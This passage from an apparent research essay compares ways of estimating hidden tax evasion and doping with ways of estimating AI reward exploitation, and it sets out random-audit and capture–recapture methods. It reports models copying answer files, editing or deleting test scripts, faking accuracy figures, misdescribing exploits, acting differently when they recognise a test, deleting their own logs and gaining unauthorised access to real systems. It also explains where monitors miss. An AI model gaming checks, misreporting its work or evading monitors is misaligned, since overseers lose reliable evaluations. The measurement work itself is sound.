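The researchers also found that 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE*, 0.25% of the total, had handled 1.3% of its papers but 30.2% of those it later retracted. More than half of these editors had also written papers that the journal retracted. Such concentration makes estimates from a few journals unreliable, because the rate will be much higher if the sample happens to include a journal that a paper mill has infiltrated.

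Richardson and colleagues calculate that the number of suspected paper mill papers doubles every 1.5 years, compared with 15 years for scientific papers as a whole. Their list of 32,786 suspected papers comes from people who search for them, and there are now more searchers with better tools. As the researchers acknowledge, some of the growth could therefore come from improved detection.

### Hidden income in food purchases

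People who hide income from the tax office still spend it. In *An Expenditure-Based Estimate of Britain's Black Economy*, Christopher Pissarides and Guglielmo Weber (1989) used spending data from the 1982 Family Expenditure Survey to estimate how much income self-employed people in Britain concealed. They chose spending on food because almost every household buys food and has little reason to lie about how much it spends.

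They first measured how food spending rises with income among employees, whose reported incomes they assumed to be accurate. They then compared employees with self-employed people who reported the same income and had similar households. In simplified form, their equation is

log(food spending) = a + b × log(reported income) + g × (1 if self-employed, otherwise 0) + household characteristics

Here b measures how strongly food spending responds to income, and g measures the extra food spending of the self-employed. If their true income is k times what they report, and they buy food in the same way as employees, then g must equal b × log(k). Rearranging gives

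true income ÷ reported income = k = exp(g ÷ b)

Suppose that b is 0.4, so 10% more income goes with about 4% more spending on food. If self-employed households spend 19% more on food than employees with the same reported income, then g is log(1.19), or 0.174, and k is exp(0.174 ÷ 0.4), or 1.54. They would be hiding about 35% of their true income. Pissarides and Weber similarly estimated that true self-employment income was 1.55 times the reported figure, which implied a black economy of about 5.5% of Britain's GDP.

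The method depends on assuming that self-employed people and employees with the same true income and similar households buy the same amount of food. If the self-employed in the example would spend 5% more anyway, perhaps because they count some business meals as household food, k falls to 1.37 and the hidden share to 27%. Small differences in taste matter this much because food spending responds weakly to income, so the formula converts any gap in spending into a larger gap in income.

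Unstable incomes cause a similar problem. A shopkeeper who has a bad year may report the low income honestly but keep buying food as usual, and so look like an evader. Pissarides and Weber allowed for this by assuming that spending depends on people's usual income, and by making assumptions about how much more self-employed people's incomes vary than employees' incomes.

The incomes also came from a survey, not tax returns, so the estimate misses income that people hide from the tax office but report to an interviewer. If people are more honest in surveys than on tax returns, the method understates tax evasion. Unlike a random audit, it can detect income that left no record for an examiner to find. But it gives only a group average, so it cannot show which households hide income, or whether most hide a little or a few hide a lot.

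### Retests of Olympic samples

Retests can show that athletes whom earlier tests had cleared were doping. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) keeps samples from each Games for years so that laboratories can test them again with better methods. Before the samples from Beijing 2008 and London 2012 were retested, chemists had discovered breakdown products of some steroids that remain in urine much longer than those the original tests could detect. Many of the new positives involved two old steroids, stanozolol and turinabol.

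By July 2016 the IOC had retested 1,243 samples from the two Games and reported positive results for 98 athletes, 60 from Beijing and 38 from London. By the time the ITA closed the London programme in 2022, retesting had uncovered 73 violations and athletes had lost 31 medals. Tests during the London Games had led to only nine violations. The original testing therefore found at most 9 of the 82 violations now known from the samples, or 11%. Its true sensitivity was probably lower, because the newer methods also miss some doping, including most transfusions of an athlete's own blood.

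The 98 positives equal 7.9% of the samples retested by 2016, but this is not the share of all Olympic athletes who doped. The IOC focused first on athletes who might compete at the 2016 Games in Rio de Janeiro, then on medallists, and it also considered which sports and countries were high-risk. Weightlifters and track and field athletes made up a large share of the positives. The two Games had produced nearly 10,000 samples, so the overall rate could range from about 1%, if all the samples not retested were clean, to nearly 8%, if they would test positive as often as the retested ones. Retesting a random selection of stored samples would narrow that range, at least for drugs that remain detectable after years in a freezer.

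Even retesting every sample would give only a minimum estimate of doping in the year before the Games, because a retest cannot detect a drug that left the body before the athlete gave the sample.

### Leaked bank records

Leaks reveal tax evasion that examiners had no practical way to find. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2019) matched names from two leaks to official income and wealth records in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. The leaks were client records that an employee had taken from HSBC's private bank in Switzerland, and the Panama Papers, files from a law firm that set up offshore companies. An offshore account is legal if its owner declares it, so the researchers relied most on the HSBC records, which they could compare with what people had reported to the tax authorities. The Panama Papers show who owned a company but not whether the owner evaded tax.

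The richest 0.01% of households owned about half of the hidden wealth in the HSBC records. The researchers combined that pattern with separate estimates of Scandinavians' total offshore wealth and calculated that these households evaded about 25% of the tax they owed. Random audits had found evasion of less than 5% at every level of wealth. The difference supports Guyton and colleagues' argument that random audits in the United States miss the methods the very rich use to hide money.

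The leaks show that particular people had hidden accounts, but the 25% also assumes that clients of the leaked institutions are typical of everyone who hides money abroad. Those institutions were not a random sample, and HSBC's Swiss clients may have been richer than people who hid money elsewhere. Suppose a country's residents hide €10 billion abroad. If the richest group holds half of it, as in the leak, that group hides €5 billion. If the group's share across all banks is only 30%, the correct figure is €3 billion, and the estimate based on the leak overstates the group's evasion by two thirds.

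Alstadsæter and colleagues therefore also examined people in Norway and Sweden who had come forward under tax amnesties, which let evaders declare hidden money without the usual penalties. Hidden wealth was highly concentrated among the rich in this group too. This makes it less likely that HSBC's choice of clients produced the result. However, people choose whether to accept an amnesty, and some may have accepted because they feared their own bank's records would be leaked next.

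## What current counts of AI reward exploitation measure

Published rates of reward exploitation by AI range from 0% to about 80%, and the rates for a single model can differ almost as much. They vary this widely even though organisations that test AI systems can usually see much more than tax examiners or doping testers, because they keep transcripts of the work. Tax examiners rarely see cash change hands, and a urine sample shows only what is still in an athlete's body.

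METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. It reports exploits in 0.7% of runs by OpenAI's model o3 on HCAST, a suite of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, exploits were more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, or because the tasks were harder.

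METR also searched the two suites differently. HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, so cheating doesn't show up as an unusually high score, and METR had another AI model read the runs and report suspicious ones. On RE-Bench, staff investigated unusually high scores, then read every run from the three groups of tasks where they had found exploits. This reading revealed far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed to produce a high score. Part of the 43-fold difference may come from how thoroughly METR looked.

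### What each detector can see

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared several detectors on the same work. They gave three AI coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder that also contained most of the tests used to grade the program. An agent could copy the expected answers into its program or rewrite the testing script. The researchers reviewed the submissions their automatic detectors had flagged and confirmed 14 exploits.

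One detector used held-out tests, which the agents never saw. A program that merely contains the answers to the visible tests should pass those and fail the held-out ones. The detector caught seven of the 14 exploits. It also flagged three heuristic solutions, which use shortcuts such as returning zero for every large input, and four legitimate programs that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual case. Some of the missed exploits contained so few answers that they failed even the visible tests.

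A check for edited test files reliably detects changes to them, but 13 of the 14 exploits did not change those files. The check caught the other one, in which Google's Gemini agent altered the testing script. It also flagged five cases in which Gemini deleted the script after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up.

An AI judge that read the problem and the finished program did better. Gabor and colleagues report that GPT-5, used as the judge, missed 2 of 12 exploits by two of the agents (16.7%) and wrongly flagged 1% of honest submissions. Both misses involved problems with a faulty test, which the judge could not see. With so few exploits, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 2% to 48%. They also spot-checked some of the submissions that no detector had flagged and assumed that the rest were honest. Any exploit among the rest would therefore count as honest work, much as the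 IRS's model leaves out income that no examiner finds.

According to Gabor and colleagues, METR's own AI monitor had the same miss rate on GPT-5 runs but wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. METR found exploits in 18 of 789 runs. A monitor with those error rates would catch about 15 of those 18 and also flag about 35 honest runs. Human review can remove most false flags, but reviewing only flagged runs can't recover the missed exploits. Reviewers also make mistakes. METR notes that cheating is easy to recognise when a model describes it, but otherwise a reviewer may need to know the task well and read the code closely.

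Other detectors examine what an agent did to reach its answer. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, logged the commands that 13 models ran and the files they opened, and wrote rules to flag six kinds of exploit. In one run, o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. It found a file where the grading software kept the answers and copied them. The answers were correct, so held-out tests would have passed them, but the rules flagged o3 for opening the file.

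Rules detect only the kinds of exploit that somebody has thought of. To check the rules, Thaman read 50 randomly chosen flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. But with a sample of 50, up to about 6% of all unflagged runs could still contain one. The rules detected exploits in 6.5% of runs on average, so the true rate could be almost double the detected one.

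Some researchers avoid needing a judge by making honest success impossible. For the ImpossibleBench benchmark, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic altered tests to contradict the instructions, so an honest program must fail and any pass reveals an exploit. Some leading models cheated in most cases, according to *Background*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But this only measures what models do when honest work can't succeed. Gabor and colleagues add that some models passed by correcting a test that was plainly wrong, which many programmers would welcome if the instructions had not forbidden it. The method also misses agents that try to cheat and fail.

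Comparing a flawed test with a strict one also works on solvable tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems built for this purpose, with 26 known kinds of flaw. In one training run, many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed test was too weak to detect.

### Rates and their denominators

In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI describes searching transcripts from its own past evaluations for cheating. Three AI models read each transcript, along with information about the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. The list included an "other" category for anything unexpected. Staff then checked the successful cases, but CAISI warns that the tool may have missed some and that its figures are not absolute claims about any model.

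*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many newer figures. The most recent come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which reports tests of Anthropic's models on tasks designed to tempt them into cheating.

| Model | Tasks | Detected rate | Share of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
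| o3 | HCAST | 0.7% | Runs | METR |
| o3 | RE-Bench | 30.4% | Runs | Gabor and colleagues, citing METR |
| GPT-5 | HCAST and RE-Bench | 2.3% | 789 runs | Gabor and colleagues, citing METR |
| GPT-5 | EvilGenie, clear problems | 0.7% | 145 submissions | Gabor and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | EvilGenie, problems whose tests reject valid answers | 44% | 9 submissions | Gabor and colleagues |
| o4-mini | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 1.0% | 498 runs, counting only programs fitted to the tests that passed | CAISI |
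| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reward Hacking Benchmark | 0% | About 275 tasks and chains of tasks | Thaman |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reward Hacking Benchmark | 13.9% | About 275 tasks and chains of tasks | Thaman |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode | About 80% | Runs, including failed attempts to cheat | Rogero, citing METR |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 63% | Successful solutions only, from 731 runs | Rogero, citing the software company Cursor |
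| Claude Opus 5.5 | Tempting tasks | About 30% | Runs | peralice |
| Fable 5.2 | Tempting tasks | About 10% | Runs | peralice |

The 63% for Opus 4.8 is the share of successful solutions that the model looked up instead of working out. If half of the 731 runs succeeded, these lookups would make up about 32% of all runs. The zero for Opus 4.5 has a 95% upper limit of 1.3%, so the model may still cheat sometimes.

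Counting failed attempts can change a rate more than changing the denominator does. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved a challenge by looking up the solution online three times, and o3 once. In another comparison, all 14 models tried to guess the secret answer to at least one challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. Counting these failed guesses would make cheating on Cybench look normal for some models instead of rare.

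These counts depend on definitions as much as the counts of duplicated images did. Gabor and colleagues found exploits in 2.1% of Claude Sonnet 4's submissions on the clear problems, or 22.8% if heuristic solutions count too. CAISI counts any solution that defeats the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the model could have known the evaluator would object. The doping surveys, by contrast, counted only athletes who "knowingly" broke the rules.

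Different detectors can also give different rates for the same model on the same tasks. Gabor and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4, where held-out tests gave a rate of 5% and an AI classifier gave 14%. Both gave 1% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The detected rate depends heavily on the tasks. When Thaman made the honest solutions harder without adding new ways to cheat, the rate rose for all 13 models, from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Restricting access to files and tightening the grading cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how many tasks the models completed. A developer could therefore report a much lower rate after fixing its tests, even if the model was just as inclined to cheat.

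Exploits also distort measurements of what models can do. METR (2026) estimated the length of software tasks, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if exploits counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement. It had detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

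### Positive tests and random audits

Most of these counts resemble counts of positive drug tests. Evaluators look for known exploits, often on tasks where they expect to find them, and then confirm the positives. METR's search of high scores on RE-Bench was more like a tax audit prompted by suspicion. EvilGenie deliberately puts the tests where agents can edit them. Thaman's benchmark is less artificial because it only copies weaknesses from existing public benchmarks, but its tasks aren't a random sample of the work people give AI systems.

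Transcripts of ordinary use are more relevant to prevalence. Rogero cites a study by the research group Transluce that examined real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases. These behaviors overlap with reward exploitation but aren't the same, since a model can lie about its success without exploiting a test, and vice versa.

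Even a comparison of two models on the same tasks is valid only if the detector catches the same share of each model's exploits. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2's exploit rate was about a third of Opus 5.5's. At first, peralice suspected that the grading software had flagged Fable's few runs by mistake, because Fable's descriptions of its solutions looked honest. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code and that Fable had cheated. If other models describe their exploits more openly, a quick review would make Fable look better than it is.

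Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as athletes can when they know the date of a championship. On one tempting task, Fable 5.2's exploitation rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice told it, in one added sentence, that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same sentence, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a few days' work.

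Figures in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 suggest that the problem extends beyond one task. A system card is the safety report that accompanies a new model, and Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. In 43% of transcripts from automated audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the results of the other tests.

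A few parts of this work resemble random audits, including Thaman's check of 50 unflagged runs. In another, METR gave OpenAI an AI classifier, which OpenAI ran on a subset of 2,752 past queries that METR had made to o3. OpenAI returned the 15 that looked most suspicious and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about exploits in the flagged cases. The random sample could be used to estimate how much the classifier missed, but ten queries are far too few, because even if all of them were clean, up to about a quarter of the remaining queries could contain exploits.

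A targeted search differs from a random audit, however many transcripts it covers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The search had left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is some evidence that the search can find incidents of this kind, but not that it can find incidents that leave different traces.

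Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a tiny rate, but most of those transcripts showed no sign that the model had internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed a far higher rate on a single hacking challenge with open internet access, where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Neither rate measures how often Claude models take such actions in general, and both include misconduct other than reward exploitation. AISI also tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

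### Work without an answer key

One of Thaman's tasks required a trained prediction model and a report on its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission and found that the program never opened the model. It then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file as the model. The submission passed every automatic check the agent could see, and Thaman caught it only by recalculating the results on hidden data.

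Nobody can recalculate the right answer to a literature review, a research plan or a legal strategy in this way, so a wrong conclusion that looks well supported can pass every check. A detected rate of 2% could mean that 2.5% of reports are bad, if reviewers catch four in five bad reports, or that 10% are, if they catch one in five. The error rates of EvilGenie's judge, METR's monitor and Thaman's rules don't help to choose between these estimates, because they come from tasks where researchers could settle disputes by examining code, logs or hidden results.

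The limited evidence suggests that evaluators do worse as the work gets more complicated. Gabor and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench's finding that AI judges were much less accurate on changes to large programs than on short programming problems. Neither that finding nor the poor result in *Catching One in Five* gives an error rate for open-ended research or advice, where judges might be more or less accurate.

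Human experts can find some of the faults in such work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to write reports on biology problems. Expert graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also notes that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only superficially relevant. But measuring the experts' error rate would require knowing how many convincing mistakes they accepted.

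Developers face the same uncertainty when they judge whether their models are safe. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions as low. It had raised the rating from "very low" because the cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable and Mythos 5.1. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The three METR researchers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They had read only the risk report, so their review did not independently test those methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell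 whether training has made models safer or only taught them to game the tests.

METR was more positive about OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had found and shared incidents in which the model cheated and concealed its misbehaviour, and METR took this as a sign that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. The argument is weaker for conduct that a model hides well, just as US tax examiners find plenty of ordinary underreporting but rarely notice offshore accounts. METR itself warns that it might become more worried if future models misbehave much less often in tests, because they may have learned to evade detection. It argues that ruling this out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't usually get before a model's release.

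## Random audits of AI work, corrected for missed exploits

A random audit could show how common reward exploitation is in ordinary work, which counts from purpose-built tests and suspicious runs can't. A developer would pick transcripts of real work at random, have skilled reviewers check each one thoroughly, and correct the result for what the reviewers missed. Auditing real use also helps because models often recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Nobody seems to have published such an audit of reward exploitation, although researchers have tried several of its parts separately.

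### Drawing the sample

A developer could first sort transcripts into groups by type of task, length and how suspicious they look to an AI monitor. Suppose it stores 1 million transcripts in a month, and the monitor rates 20,000 of them as suspicious. Reviewers check 1,000 random transcripts from each group:

| Monitor's rating | Transcripts | Checked | Exploits found | Estimated exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
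| Suspicious | 20,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Not suspicious | 980,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 4,900 |

Weighting the groups by size, as tax agencies do, gives 10,900 exploits, or 1.1% of transcripts. The monitor caught about 55% of the exploits that reviewers would find, so auditing only suspicious transcripts would have missed almost half. The estimate of 4,900 missed exploits is based on just five that reviewers found, and sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 1,600 to 11,400. The total would be most precise if reviewers made nearly nine tenths of their checks on transcripts that the monitor cleared, even though most of those checks would find nothing.

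Reading a transcript is often not enough, and reviewers may have to run the code, recalculate the results or look up the sources. For long work, they may have time to redo only part. If a literature review cites 200 papers, ten of them invented, a reviewer who looks up 20 at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one is invented, the chance is 10%. The sensitivity of a partial check follows from the sampling, provided the reviewer recognises an invented paper on looking it up.

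### Easier and harder than a tax audit

Reviewers of AI work have fuller records than most tax examiners, and they can repair a suspected flaw in a task and rerun it to see whether the system still succeeds. Several reviewers can check the same transcript without knowing each other's verdicts, whereas the IRS says it can't audit the same taxpayer twice. Auditing stored transcripts requires nothing from the AI system, while a random tax audit makes even honest taxpayers find receipts and answer questions. It also can't change the behaviour under review, which has already happened.

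However, the records are not always complete. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that ordinary logging software loses records, and cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own logs, sometimes without being prompted, when doing so raised their reward. A transcript may also omit the state of a database or website at the time, so a rerun will not always reproduce the original conditions.

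Reviewers' time is a bigger obstacle. If each check takes four hours, 2,000 transcripts require 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers also need to understand the work. A software engineer can spot a program that copies the expected answers, but few people can tell whether an unfamiliar method in a biology report is sound. A developer could report separately how much work no available reviewer can judge, since counting that work as honest would make the estimate too low.

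Transcripts also contain private conversations, which developers usually can't share with outsiders. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute. They took a random sample of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. Newer OpenAI models rewrote the last reply in each conversation, and an AI judge graded the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. About 95% of the resulting rates were within a factor of 11 of the rates in ChatGPT's traffic.

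The substitute worked much less well for agent behaviour, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations, while reward exploitation often happens during long tasks with files and tests. Both sets of rates also relied on AI judging, so behaviour that the judge consistently missed would be absent from both.

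### Correcting the count

Suppose reviewers audit a simple random sample of 2,000 transcripts and flag 30, or 1.5%. If they catch 70% of exploits and never flag honest work, the true rate is 1.5% ÷ 0.7, or 2.1%. If they catch only 35%, it is 4.3%. If they also flag 1% of honest transcripts by mistake, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives much lower figures:

| | No false positives | 1% false positives |
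|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 70% of exploits | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Reviewers catch 35% of exploits | 4.3% | 1.5% |

Because nearly all the transcripts are honest, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 20 of the 30 flags, leaving about ten real exploits. At a rate of 1.5%, mistakes could account for every flag. The same audit result fits true rates from 0.7% to 4.3%, before allowing for sampling error. Including sampling error turns the 1.5% estimate in the bottom right of the table into a range from about 0.2% to 3.3%.

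Removing false positives takes much less work than finding missed exploits, because other experts need to re-examine only the 30 flagged transcripts, not the 1,970 that passed. *Catching One in Five* studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. One batch of reviews raised 147 suspected problems, and a second check designed to refute each one confirmed only 85. A second check can also dismiss real exploits. If reviewers catch 70% of exploits and the second check wrongly dismisses one in ten of those, the sensitivity of the whole audit falls to 63%.

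Researchers have used this correction for other problems with AI. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security weaknesses in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills. On a validation set of 200 skills, the classifier caught 52 of 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 harmless ones. The corrected rate was almost the same, at 26.5%, because the missed weaknesses and false flags nearly cancelled out. They would not cancel out for a behaviour present in 1% of transcripts, where the same classifier would produce about seven false flags for every correct one.

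The margin of error should include uncertainty about the reviewers' accuracy as well as about the sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for corrected AI judgements and a way to narrow it by choosing how to divide the validation cases between true and false examples.

Developers could also combine a small expert audit with an AI judge that reads far more transcripts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes one such method, called PPI++:

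estimate = reviewers' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in the sample)

Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose reviewers find exploits in 1.5% of the sample, the judge flags 3.0% of the sample and 3.5% of other transcripts, and λ is 0.4. The estimate is then 1.7%, which is higher than 1.5% because the sample happened to contain slightly fewer suspicious transcripts than the rest. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method stays stable when the judge is weak. But it treats the reviewers' verdicts as correct, so it doesn't adjust for exploits they missed.

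### Planting known exploits

A developer can measure how often reviewers miss exploits by mixing transcripts with known exploits into the ones they review, without telling them which are planted. If the reviewers find 70 of 100 planted exploits, their estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% interval of 60–78%. The developer can measure false positives in the same way, using transcripts that other experts have already checked and found honest.

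*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) provides suitable material in TRACE, a set of 517 artificial transcripts of coding work, 249 of them harmless. Three software engineers checked whether the transcripts were realistic and whether they contained an exploit. The researchers kept about 81%, and the engineers rejected more of the subjective types of exploit, such as needlessly complex code. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes some of the exploits that people find hardest to recognise.

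If real exploits are subtler than planted ones, the corrected rate will be too low. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the half of real exploits that resemble the planted ones, but only 10% of the other half. They then catch 40% overall. If they correctly flag 30 of 2,000 transcripts, the true rate is about 3.8%, but a correction based on the planted exploits would give 2.1%. Planting more exploits of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around that estimate without removing the bias.

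An AI detector's sensitivity can change considerably from one set of exploits to another. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models as detectors on transcripts from six public collections. Four of the models caught a share of exploits 25–28 percentage points lower in two collections of long, tool-using transcripts, one of them TRACE, than in the other four. The collections also differ in their types of exploit and in how researchers labelled them, so length and tool use may not explain the whole drop. The study excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), so it didn't measure how well the detectors work on the longest tasks.

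A better set of planted exploits would match the length and subject of real work and include several levels of difficulty of detection. Skilled people or AI models could create some of them while trying to get them past the reviewers. Reporting the sensitivity at each level would show how much the final estimate depends on how subtle real exploits are.

Low sensitivity can also result from how an organisation handles its reviewers' findings. The AI judge in *Catching One in Five* wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the software that passed or failed each conversation never used them, and all 220 passed. A test with planted exploits should therefore cover the whole process, up to the final count.

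### Comparing reviewers

The IRS uses detection controlled estimation to estimate what its examiners miss. The method would be easier to defend for AI transcripts than for tax returns because a developer, unlike the IRS, can assign cases to reviewers at random, so each reviewer's cases differ from the others' only by chance.

Suppose four reviewers each check 500 of the 2,000 transcripts and find 12, 9, 6 and 3 exploits. If the best reviewer missed nothing, the true rate is 12 in 500, or 2.4%, and the team found 30 of about 48 exploits. But if all four were equally skilled, results at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Each reviewer would need to check many more transcripts before the developer could rely on the differences between reviewers.

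Having two reviewers check some of the same transcripts would help. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops methods for cases where nobody has recorded which defects both inspectors found. According to the paper, such records should allow more precise estimates. No published study seems to have applied detection controlled estimation to people or AI models reviewing AI work.

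### Estimating the total from overlap

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two detectors to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists developed it to estimate the size of animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals. Software engineers later adapted it. An article from USENIX, a computing association, describes a 1993 paper by Vander Wiel and Votta on whether engineers could use several parallel reviews of a design to estimate how many flaws remained undiscovered.

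Suppose one detector finds 60 exploits in a set of transcripts, another finds 50 in the same set, and 30 appear on both lists. The second detector found 30 of the first one's 60, so its sensitivity seems to be 50%. Its 50 finds should then be half of the total:

estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two lists contain 80 different exploits out of an estimated total of about 100, so about 20 are on neither list. Because the counts are small, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 84 to 115.

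The calculation assumes that the detectors work independently, so that an exploit missed by one is no harder than average for the other. Two detectors will often struggle with the same exploits. In the next example, half of 200 exploits are obvious and half are subtle:

| | True number | Found by first detector | Found by second detector | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
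| Obvious exploits | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 | 100 |
| Subtle exploits | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| All exploits together | 200 | 90 | 80 | 57 | 126 |

The formula gives the right total for each kind of exploit separately but misses 74 exploits when researchers combine the two kinds. The large overlap among obvious exploits makes both detectors look more sensitive than they are. Separating the kinds would help, but the estimate for subtle exploits would then depend on a single exploit that both detectors found. If another 50 exploits were invisible to both detectors, every number in the table except the true total would stay the same.

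Researchers can use an odds ratio to show how much the estimate depends on assuming that the detectors are independent. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of the second detector finding an exploit are twice as high if the first has found it. In the earlier example with lists of 60 and 50, the corrected number of unseen exploits is 20 multiplied by the odds ratio. A ratio of 2 would raise the total to 120, and a ratio of 5 would raise it to 180. In the table, the true ratio is about 6.5. With a third detector, researchers can estimate how strongly pairs of detectors overlap, but they still need an assumption about what all three miss.

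False flags, by contrast, raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, describes how errors in genetic tests can create "ghost" animals that researchers never catch again. These add to the count of marked animals but not to the overlap. If the detectors with 60 and 50 real finds each added 20 false flags not shared by the other, the estimate would rise from 100 to 80 × 70 ÷ 30, or 187. Experts should therefore confirm flagged cases before anyone uses the formula.

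Existing AI studies already have some of the data this would need. Gabor and colleagues, for example, caught seven exploits with held-out tests and a different one by checking for edited test files. With no overlap, the formula would divide by zero. A version for small counts, called Chapman's estimate, adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end:

estimated total = (7 + 1) × (1 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) − 1 = 15

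This estimate is close to the 14 exploits that the researchers confirmed, but only by luck, since the standard error is about 7.5. The two detectors also look for different things, which tends to make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

Theodoro tested capture–recapture on a related problem, estimating how many actions of AI agents were missing from their logs. A separate program kept the true count. In the main experiment, two kinds of log lost records during the same outages, so their overlap revealed little about what both had lost. With those two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the final state of the system the agents worked on raised this to 269 of 277. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults. If those count as failures, the interval based on all three sources contained the true count in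 90% of runs.

Two AI judges that share an underlying model and read the same transcript may resemble the two logs that failed together. Rerunning the task on hidden data would be a more independent check. But researchers can't tell from the estimate itself whether their detectors are independent enough. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the final state did not show. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before.

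Theodoro found a few other uses of capture–recapture with AI, including one that estimates how complete an AI security audit is. In another, AI judges looked for labelling errors, but the intervals were too wide for the estimate to improve on a simple count. None of these studies estimates reward exploitation, and nobody else seems to have published such an estimate.

### Exploits too rare for the sample

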